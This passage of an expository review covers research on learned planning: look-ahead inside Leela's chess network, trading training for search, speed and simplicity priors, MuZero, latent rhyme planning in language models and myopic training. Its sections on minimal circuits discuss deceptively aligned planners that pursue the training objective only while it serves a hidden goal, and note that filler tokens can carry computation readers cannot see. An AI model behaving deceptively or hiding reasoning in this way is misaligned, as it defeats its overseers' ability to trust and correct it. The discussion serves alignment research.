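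Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as a knight's jump. In puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the follow-up's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece would do from its new square, which is close to predicting the consequences of a move.

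A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the follow-up's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues picked positions where look-ahead was likely and do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary play. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. The researchers also followed only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

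### How far ahead, and how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles on the same network. Counting each player's turn as one move, he found that the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move (the player's fourth), the probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network, and he concludes that this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

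The strength of the effect depended on the pattern of squares. It was large when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, and nearly absent when the opponent moved to another square and the player captured there. The same patterns mattered both at the start of a line and several moves into it, which suggests that the network applies one mechanism at different distances. The head in layer 12 mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in other lines.

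Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own follow-up, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting one follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. An agent that weighs two continuations should behave this way, so the result is some evidence of evaluation, the part of the definition of planning that is hardest to demonstrate. But Cruz says he cannot tell for certain whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

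Even on the most generous reading, the network compares only a few lines, each a few moves deep. Leela's tree search examines hundreds of positions or more per move and can examine more where the position is unclear, whereas the network does the same amount of computation for every position.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the same Leela network would choose if it stopped at each successive layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but a later layer replaced it. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

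The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up's landing square had an outsized effect, and probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations just before the last layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random shifts produced.

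The network therefore contains both look-ahead and heuristics, and they can disagree. By the working definition, it plans only where the look-ahead affects the chosen move. This makes behavioural tests less reliable for excluding planners, because a network that misses a checkmate in two may still have computed it. A small change to its activations can make the ability show in its play.

### What chess play loses without search

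Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Ratings have meaning only within the pool of players that produced them.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, because it rates programs with and without search in one tournament. Its own entry is a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained on ten million human games. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in those games, which gave 15 billion estimates, and the transformer learned to reproduce them. To play, a program runs the transformer once for each legal move and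 picks the move with the highest estimate.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head on every legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head on every legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, search with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
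| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Each of its simulations is one walk down the search tree. The Leela network is the one Jenner and colleagues examined, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional rather than as a transformer.

Leela is 566 Elo points weaker when it plays from the policy head alone, so its expected score against the version with search would be about 4%. Trying every legal move recovers 126 of those points. The transformer trained on Stockfish is 412 points weaker than Stockfish, so its expected score against Stockfish would be about 9%.

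The difference looks smaller in the puzzle scores, partly because the network runs again at every move. To solve a puzzle, it has to find each of the player's moves in turn, but it does not have to work out the whole line at the start.

Against human opponents in blitz (fast games) on the website Lichess, the same transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2,299. They suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely play each other and so have poorly matched ratings, and because programs punish the transformer's tactical mistakes more severely. The rating against humans is therefore a poor measure of how much search improves play, though it does show that a network without tree search can beat nearly all people at fast chess.

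Monroe and Chalmers later trained a 243-million-parameter transformer whose layout suits the chessboard better. They rated it on the tournament scale from 1,000 games against the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. It reached 2,347 using the policy head alone, with about one thirtieth of the other network's computation per move, and 2,385 when it tried every legal move. Both ratings are still about 500 points below that of the older Leela network with search.

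The published gap is much larger in Go, where AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and its raw network 3,055. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. The raw network was still almost as strong as the earlier version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that used search to beat the European champion five games to none. The gaps in Go and chess are not directly comparable, because the programs searched for different lengths of time and draws in chess keep ratings closer together.

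In some positions, a single pass does better than search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning easily, and that evaluation took more than 100 moves to change much. In a single pass, Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and predicted a draw. The network had learned to recognise a fortress, whose consequences lie too far ahead for a search to reach.

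### Blunders and undecided wins

Strong chess players who studied the transformer's games for Ruoss and colleagues found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical mistake. In one game its bishop captured a pawn on h3, and the opponent's next move, advancing another pawn, won the bishop. Long tactical lines are harder for a network with a fixed number of layers, but such a network can also fail on short ones, as Leela did with the forgotten checkmates. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela solved the forgotten puzzles when they gave it enough search.

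The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Its training data gave every position with a forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate took, so a checkmate in three and a checkmate in five had the same score. The network had no record of its earlier choices and could switch to a different line of play at each move. As a result, it sometimes drew or even lost.

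Ruoss and colleagues worked around the network's wandering in won positions by calling Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all had an estimated chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation matched, the program played the one that Stockfish ranked highest. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search in those positions. A label that counted the moves to checkmate might have prevented much of the wandering, so the lack of search is not the only cause.

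Unfamiliar positions were another weakness. A smaller transformer with nine million parameters was rated 2,054 against programs in ordinary chess but only 1,539 in Fischer random chess, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The ratings come from different games, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is consistent with a policy that relies heavily on patterns from ordinary openings.

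### Shallower networks

A developer could try to exclude look-ahead by training a network with fewer layers. This weakens play far less than cutting a finished network short. When Sandmann and colleagues stopped Leela after eight of its 15 layers, its rating was 1,028, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Monroe and Chalmers trained a small network with eight layers from the start, and it reached 2,105 from the policy head alone. Both eight-layer ratings are tied to the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, so the difference of about 1,000 points is far too large to come from the rating method. As with memory in the Sokoban agents, removing a resource after training greatly exaggerates how much performance is lost by training without it.

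The eight-layer network was 242 points weaker than Monroe and Chalmers's 15-layer network. The gap was larger in tactics, where the eight-layer network solved 65.3% of the puzzles and the 15-layer network solved 93.5%. The eight-layer network also had only one fortieth of the parameters and much less training data. To isolate the effect of depth, Ruoss and colleagues gave small networks of different depths the same number of parameters. Those with two and four layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of the puzzles, while those with eight, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%.

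Halving the depth from 16 layers to eight therefore barely reduced performance in that experiment, and the large loss came below eight. If eight layers are too few for look-ahead, a depth limit could prevent it with little loss of performance. The work on Leela does not show whether they are too few, because the causal tests all used the 15-layer network. Look-ahead was most visible around layers 10 to 12 of that network, but a shallower network could learn to do it in earlier layers.

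### Exchanging training for search

More training can make up for less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies during training and had them play each other. On the largest board, he also varied the size of the search from one position to 512.

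For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed about 15 times less compute per move to play at the same strength. The exchange continued down to a search of a single position, where the program just plays the network's own move. At this rate, cutting the compute per move by a factor of 64, as when a network of fixed size goes from 64 positions to one, requires

10^(log 64 / log 15) ≈ 34

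times as much training compute. The developer pays for the extra training once and saves on every move afterwards.

Jones was surprised that training and search could so easily substitute for each other. A search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them, as in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues. The easy substitution suggests that Hex positions have a lot in common, so what the network learns from one is useful in many.

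The result may not carry over to harder problems. A 9 × 9 board is small enough that Jones's fastest agent nearly reached perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card. Each additional row and column multiplied the training compute required for perfect play by seven. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding does not address the trade-off between training and search. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks alone would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

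### What a stronger network has absorbed

Leela's network plays at a rating of 2,418 when it tries every legal move, close to AlphaZero's 2,470 with a 400-simulation search. The network now largely does internally what AlphaZero did by examining positions one after another. This is a problem for anyone who wants strong play without a planner, because the better a network plays without search, the more of the search's work it must be doing itself, either through stored heuristics or through its own look-ahead.

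A network's rating does not show whether it looks ahead or relies on stored knowledge. The fortress probably reflects stored knowledge, while the patching results are hard to explain without some look-ahead. Most of Leela's strength could still come from heuristics, since the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles that researchers selected for it. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer resembles Leela in architecture and strength, so it may look ahead too, although it learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than self-play.

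Leela also had a tree search available throughout its training and still learned to look ahead, so supplying a planner does not by itself remove a network's incentive to learn to plan. The policy head was trained to predict what the search would choose, and computing a few moves of the search is one way to do that. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. Training the network to match the search more closely on those positions would have rewarded it for acting on its look-ahead more often.

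## Penalising computation or supplying a separate planner

Leela's network learned some look-ahead, presumably because this improved its predictions in training. Developers who keep a model family that contains planners can try to make learned look-ahead less rewarding, either by penalising the computation that planning uses or by leaving the planning to a separate program that people wrote.

### Short programs and fast programs

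Many different models can fit the same training data equally well. Which of them training finds depends on the method's built-in preferences, which researchers call its prior or inductive bias. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay from 2022, defines several of these preferences by treating the trained network as a program. A simplicity prior favours programs with a short description. A speed prior favours programs that finish in few steps on an average input. Other versions translate the program into a Boolean circuit and penalise its size or its depth. (The name "speed prior" originally belonged to a specific formula by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, but alignment researchers use it for any preference for fast programs.)

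The maze robot shows how the two preferences pull apart. Suppose its maze takes 1,000 moves to cross. A list of the moves needs 2,000 bits, since two bits are enough to name one of four directions, and reading the next entry takes one step. A search program might need only 800 bits but examine 10,000 squares before each move. Let training minimise

cost = description length + λ × steps per move,

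where λ is the price of one step in bits. With λ = 0 the search program wins, at 800 against 2,000. With λ = 1 the list wins, at 2,001 against 10,800. The two break even at a λ of about 0.12. If training includes 1,000 such mazes, the lists need two million bits while the same search program still works, so the break-even price rises to about 200. A penalty that suppresses search in a narrow task may be far too weak in a varied one.

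Hubinger and colleagues hypothesise that a similar trade-off exists in real training, where pressure for short descriptions would favour planners and pressure for speed would favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. They also call a time penalty a "double-edged sword".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a planner that survives a time penalty has to save time somewhere, and can do so by pursuing a goal that is easy to compute. In its example, a child who cares only about spreading its genes would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain decides at once, but its goal only approximates the original one. A time penalty could thus make learned planners rarer but the remaining ones more likely to pursue the wrong goal.

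### The smallest circuit that solves a task

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that performs the task only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it could not, because a daemon has to work out that it should predict well, whereas a smaller circuit could have that conclusion built in and could then never decide otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues later made a broader conjecture, which they call speculative, that no circuit of minimal size or minimal depth that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

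Christiano's argument supports only the narrower claim, because it removes the reasoning about whether to do the task but not the reasoning about how to do it. If the maze robot must handle every possible arrangement of walls on a 10 × 10 grid, a wall can stand in 180 places between neighbouring squares, so a table would need about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ rows. A search that spreads outward from the exit, checking each square's neighbours and the walls between them in every round, needs about 46,000 gates to find whether a route of up to 64 moves exists. Recording distances as well would take more gates, but still far fewer than the table. Nobody has proved that the smallest circuit for this task searches, but search is far smaller than memorisation here, so a penalty on size could favour planning. A penalty on depth alone would favour the table because it is shallow, even though it is too large to build.

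Even the narrower claim is hard to prove. The natural proof would take any daemon and construct a smaller circuit that does the same job. Christiano points out that the parts of a daemon's computation may be so entangled, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling, that no efficient procedure could construct the smaller circuit. Some tasks also require a planner. One commenter described a circuit that must simulate whatever program appears in its input. If the input describes a planner, even the smallest such circuit will run one, so any theorem would have to exclude such tasks.

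Evan Hubinger answered Christiano in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) with a proof that rests on two assumptions. The first is that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average works by searching for a policy and then running it. This might hold for tasks where the circuit has to learn something new each time, such as classifying an image according to a given set of training examples. The second is that this search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task in the set.

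Hubinger then merges the set into one large task. Each run starts in one of the original tasks and stays there, with the actions and rewards unchanged. A circuit does well enough on the merged task exactly when it does well enough on the set, so the smallest circuit is the same for both. The merged task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs.

One commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. It shows that the questions about a single task and about a set of tasks are equivalent, so the conclusion depends on whether the assumptions are true. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write the program directly. If a direct program exists, it should be faster than learning one each time, and the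 smallest circuit would contain the direct program.

Hubinger replied that stored solutions take up more space with every additional task, whereas a single learning procedure does not. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of stored solutions would do worse, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to do better. Nobody can currently settle this by experiment, because no known training method finds the smallest circuit for a realistic task.

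### Programs that build other programs

Hubinger's construction shows a weakness in speed priors that doesn't depend on the details of the proof. Suppose training selects the fastest program, and this program handles each case by searching for a second program and running it. To be fast overall, it has to search quickly, so it may accept the first adequate candidate instead of looking for the fastest one. If it tries short programs first, the second program comes from a simplicity prior, even though the developer selected for speed. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves it open.

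A later commenter on Christiano's post accepts the counterexample but sketches a way around it. If developers had a search method that was both safe and competitive with unsafe ones, and the people who evaluate a model's predictions understood why it was safer, those evaluators would trust predictions from inner models found with that method. Training would then push the model to use the method. The commenter calls it "totally unclear" whether this could work.

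The 2022 essay has the more modest aim of using a computation penalty to influence a planner's goal, without excluding planning. It compares an honest planner, which stores the training objective, with a deceptive one, which stores only a very simple goal. In every episode, the deceptive planner has to work out again that it should pursue the training objective for now. The honest planner therefore has a longer description, and the deceptive one takes more steps. If storing the objective takes 500 extra bits and working it out takes 10,000 extra steps, the penalty favours the honest planner whenever it exceeds 0.05 bits per step. The essay adds that the penalty may become ineffective if the network has a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, because the extra steps would then be spread over all the episodes.

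### What a strong penalty costs

Ordinary training already favours simple functions. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, also from 2022, warns that a prior combining several desirable properties may be hard to construct because some of them conflict. For example, simple functions tend to generalise well to new data, but simple programs may be more likely to deceive.

Hubinger's main objection to strong speed priors, quoted in the essay on speed and simplicity, is based on double descent. As networks grow, their error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. If size is a proxy for running time, the fastest network that fits the training data is at that peak. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later position, also concludes that biasing models towards less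 computation would not be competitive, though it calls the underlying claims somewhat speculative.

However, size is a poor measure of serial computation, because a wide, shallow network can have many parameters and still finish in few steps. In the chess experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, halving the depth from 16 layers to eight barely reduced performance when the number of parameters stayed the same. Double descent is therefore a stronger objection to penalties on circuit size than to penalties on depth.

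According to the essay on speed and simplicity, a moderate penalty should do little harm, but developers can't simply add one to the training score. A standard network runs a fixed number of layers on every input, so gradient descent can't reduce its running time. The essay instead proposes training a network that runs only a few times per action, and allowing more runs only if it performs badly. It reports no experiments with this method.

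The closest evidence from trained planners comes from Sokoban, where agents receive a small penalty for every step. The agents that Taufeeque and colleagues studied paced in circles despite the penalty, and other agents waited when waiting carried a smaller penalty. The penalty applied to moves rather than computation, but each move gave the network more time to compute. The small penalty therefore did not outweigh the benefit of extra planning time, although a larger one might have.

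### Why search may lose without a penalty

No penalty would be needed if ordinary training already disfavoured search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the case for learned search relies on the human programmer's idea of simplicity. Programmers prefer short code because their own time usually costs far more than the computer's. Deep learning instead works within fixed limits on computation and memory, which the essay illustrates with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A shorter program gains little under these limits, and a better heuristic could have used every operation that search spends on rejected candidates.

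On this view, a network trained end to end may be safer than an AI system that writes code, because the code would share programmers' bias towards explicit search. The FunSearch experiment is consistent with this, since a language model rewriting Python arrived at breadth-first search, while recurrent networks did poorly on the same mazes.

The essay allows that training might still produce search on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Its claim also covers only the comparison of candidate plans. A thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature by constant correction, without comparing plans, and training could produce a more elaborate policy of that type.

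The evidence from trained networks is mixed. The Sokoban agents and Leela learned look-ahead under ordinary gradient descent, but a tiny memoryless Sokoban network solved about 95% of ordinary levels.

The dispute in the comments was partly about the word "search". The essay's author reserves it for methods that evaluate many candidates, so a person who considers a few dozen possibilities is barely searching. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, and on his definition efficient search involves little enumeration. Another commenter expected networks to learn a large stock of heuristics that guide a small amount of search. That last description fits Leela best, because the look-ahead researchers have found in it covers only a few lines of play.

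### Handing the search to written code

Hubinger and colleagues suggest building a search procedure into the system, so that the learned part supplies only the objective. The stronger the built-in search, the less the network should gain from doing its own. If a tree search already examines the next six moves, a network that searches the first three adds little.

But the network also evaluates the positions at the edge of the search tree. Looking three moves beyond that edge would still reach positions the search has not, so learned look-ahead remains somewhat useful. How useful it is depends on how quickly the benefit of extra depth declines.

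Unlike the selection of minimal circuits, this arrangement is in real use, though developers adopted it for performance. AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator of the game's rules. DeepMind's MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, learns a substitute for the rules. Its learned part has three functions:

1. An encoder turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
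2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

A hand-coded tree search uses these functions to explore sequences of actions. Training adjusts them to predict rewards, future returns and the actions the search chooses, but not the agent's future observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a loop in which search improves the training targets, and training on them improves later searches.

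Separating the planner from the learned reward predictor makes the objective easier to control. People can read the search code and train the predictor directly for accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues note that training would then correct a bad prediction even if it happened to produce a good action. But the predictor can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. If it learned in the maze with red doors that red objects bring reward, the planner would find the most efficient route to the wrong object. MuZero's hidden state also has no fixed meaning that people can read, and its recurrent dynamics function could let the network do some planning itself.

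### Where MuZero's planner helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched MuZero's search on and off in three roles: computing the targets for training the policy, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. When search did not compute the targets, the agent computed them by looking only one step ahead. The eight tasks included Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, Atari games and simulated robots. The scores are medians on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

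| Search computes targets | Search acts in training | Search acts in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit thus came from search during training. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Training didn't require deep search, since looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

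More search at test time did not reliably improve scores. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator added only about two points. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search that ignored the policy, and it did much worse than the policy alone. It explored actions that the policy would rarely take, for which the network's value estimates were probably poor. A hand-written planner therefore still depends on learned heuristics.

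Planning also helped generalisation less than the searching maze robot would suggest. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on five, ten or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than an agent trained on the new mazes could have done. The maze robot adapts at once because it has an exact map and an exact test for success, whereas MuZero's estimates of future reward were fitted to the training mazes.

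The score of 90.3% is encouraging for a developer who wants to use a planner only in training, because that agent acts from its policy network alone. But the network may have learned to plan internally, as Leela's did, and Hamrick and colleagues did not look inside it. They also did not test whether supplying a written planner reduces learned planning, and Hubinger and colleagues offer only an argument that it does. A direct test would train matching networks with strong, weak and no search, then use causal interventions to compare how much each one looks ahead. The Leela result alone can't settle the question, because Jenner and colleagues had no matching network trained without search.

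## Planning by language models within a single pass

Most language models run without a hand-written planner, so any planning happens either in the text they write, where people can read it, or inside the network. Researchers test how much happens inside by checking what a model can work out before it writes the next word, with no written reasoning.

### How a transformer produces a token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token per forward pass. Each pass starts from the latest token and goes through a fixed stack of layers (62 in the open model Gemma-3-27B). The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next pass starts from that token.

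Through attention, each layer can also read what the layer below it computed at earlier positions, but these results only feed into higher layers. A result from layer 30 at one word can influence layers 31 to 62 at later words, but it can't return to layer 1 unless the model writes it down. Earlier positions therefore let the network do more computation in parallel without lengthening the longest chain of steps, which still equals the number of layers. The recurrent Sokoban agents, by contrast, could lengthen the chain by waiting.

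The way language models are trained seems to provide little incentive for planning. In the first and longest stage of training, the network processes existing text and is scored at each position on the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Its own predictions never enter the text, so a bad prediction doesn't change what comes later in the sentence. Researchers call this method teacher forcing.

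This argument has two problems. First, people plan what they write, so predicting their next word can require guessing what they will write later. For example, "an" becomes more likely than "a" if the coming noun is "accountant". Second, the scores at later positions depend on what the network stored at earlier ones, so training adjusts the computation at earlier positions to help with later predictions.

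### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of such planning comes from a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. To check, they replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, in which most internal units (called features) each stand for one recognisable concept.

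Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature from another poem, the model ended the line with "green", although it didn't rhyme. These changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

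In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute model may have missed some of these features, or the original model may not always plan. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

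"Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so the model held two alternatives. It selected one word and wrote towards it, which meets the weak definition of planning in work on language models. Bush and colleagues also require evaluation of the alternatives, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model worked out the line each word would lead to and preferred the better one. It may have followed only the stronger association.

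### How far ahead open models look

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the open Qwen-3 models for forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and this causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words leading up to that word. A model that represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" plans forward but not backward, because it would have written "is" anyway.

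In the researchers' simplest task, models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires choosing "a" or "an" before naming the profession. The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but did worse on those cases when the researchers switched off its features for words like "accountant". Amplifying the same features fivefold corrected many mistakes, including those of smaller models. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but they didn't use that answer early enough to choose the right verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

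Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen could steer it to a different rhyme about 40% of the time by changing its rhyme features at the end of the first line. They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model finish them. It reached the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the steered lines had led up to that rhyme no better than the original ones. They conclude that the models plan forward but hardly plan backward when writing couplets.

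Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between one and 32 billion parameters. They also steered models towards new rhymes, but they tested backward planning differently. They took a finished second line, deleted its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete what was left. Every model produced the original kind of rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line had led up to it. They call implicit planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters.

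The two papers disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Beating chance is an easier test than showing that steering makes a line fit the new rhyme better, and both groups found that most of the preparation happens near the end of the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of it to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end. In one example, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring", and steering changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models attended to the rhyme when the line was nearly over, and occasionally prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". These models seem to plan the last few words rather than the whole line.

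Ma and Rui measured how far ahead such information reaches in ordinary prose. Their probes became steadily less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. How far ahead the information reaches thus seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast between two other tasks. For strings generated from a grammar, the early computation mainly concerned the next few tokens, while for path-finding it also carried information about much later ones. Neither measurement shows whether the models used the information.

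A model's size affects whether it stores a rhyme at the line break, but does not determine it. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in every layer at once, the rhyme changed 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% of the time in the 13 other models, one of which had 70 billion parameters. The poem alone does not show whether the model stored the rhyme at the line break or looked back for it later.

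### Blocking credit from later words

A developer could try to stop a model from preparing for later words by changing how training assigns credit. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried this to separate two explanations for the information that probes find. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something at the current word only because a later word will need it. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the network computes what helps with the current prediction, which also happens to help later. For example, the fact that a sentence is about one dog helps predict both the next word and the verb several words later.

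Training calculates how a small change in the network's parameters would affect its errors. Let ℓⱼ be the error at position *j* and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at position *i*. The full adjustment is then based on the sum

Σᵢ Σ₍ⱼ ≥ ᵢ₎ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current position, and those with *j* > *i* train the network to store information useful at later positions. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training removes the second group. Later positions can still read what earlier ones computed, but training no longer shapes the earlier computation to make it useful to them. Any performance gap between the two kinds of training measures the value of pre-caching.

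The paper tests the method on a task that requires preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number *x* and a switch. When the switch is off, the network must repeat *x*. When the switch is on, it must output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this by computing each sine when the number arrives and adding up ten stored values later. Computing all ten sines at once is much harder. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, while myopic training reached only 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Ordinary training still learned to prepare when the switch was on just 1% of the time, although about nine in ten of the stored sines were never used.

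Myopic training reduced performance much less on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The difference of 0.12 means that the probability the myopic model gave the correct token was about 11% lower on geometric average. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where a model has little stored preparation to use, and worse later.

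Two other experiments suggest that this figure is too low for more capable models. Among the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. The researchers applied myopic training to models that had already been trained normally, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had learned. In the second experiment, they trained networks from scratch to multiply. When the first number had up to three digits, both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results. When multiplying four-digit by eight-digit numbers, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. The loss is therefore small in average prose but large in calculations that need several stored intermediate results.

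Myopic training also affected how the networks used meaningless tokens. When the researchers padded the numbers with extra zeros, the ordinary network improved, presumably because it used the passes over the zeros to calculate, but the myopic network got worse. This matters to anyone who wants a model's reasoning to stay readable, since a reader can't tell from a row of zeros what the model calculated while processing them.

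Myopic training is a limited restriction because it removes one incentive but leaves the model family unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that it leads to a myopic network, but only under mathematical conditions, including convexity, that real networks don't meet. The method also gives up useful, harmless computation, since most pre-caching, such as storing a sine for later use, isn't planning.

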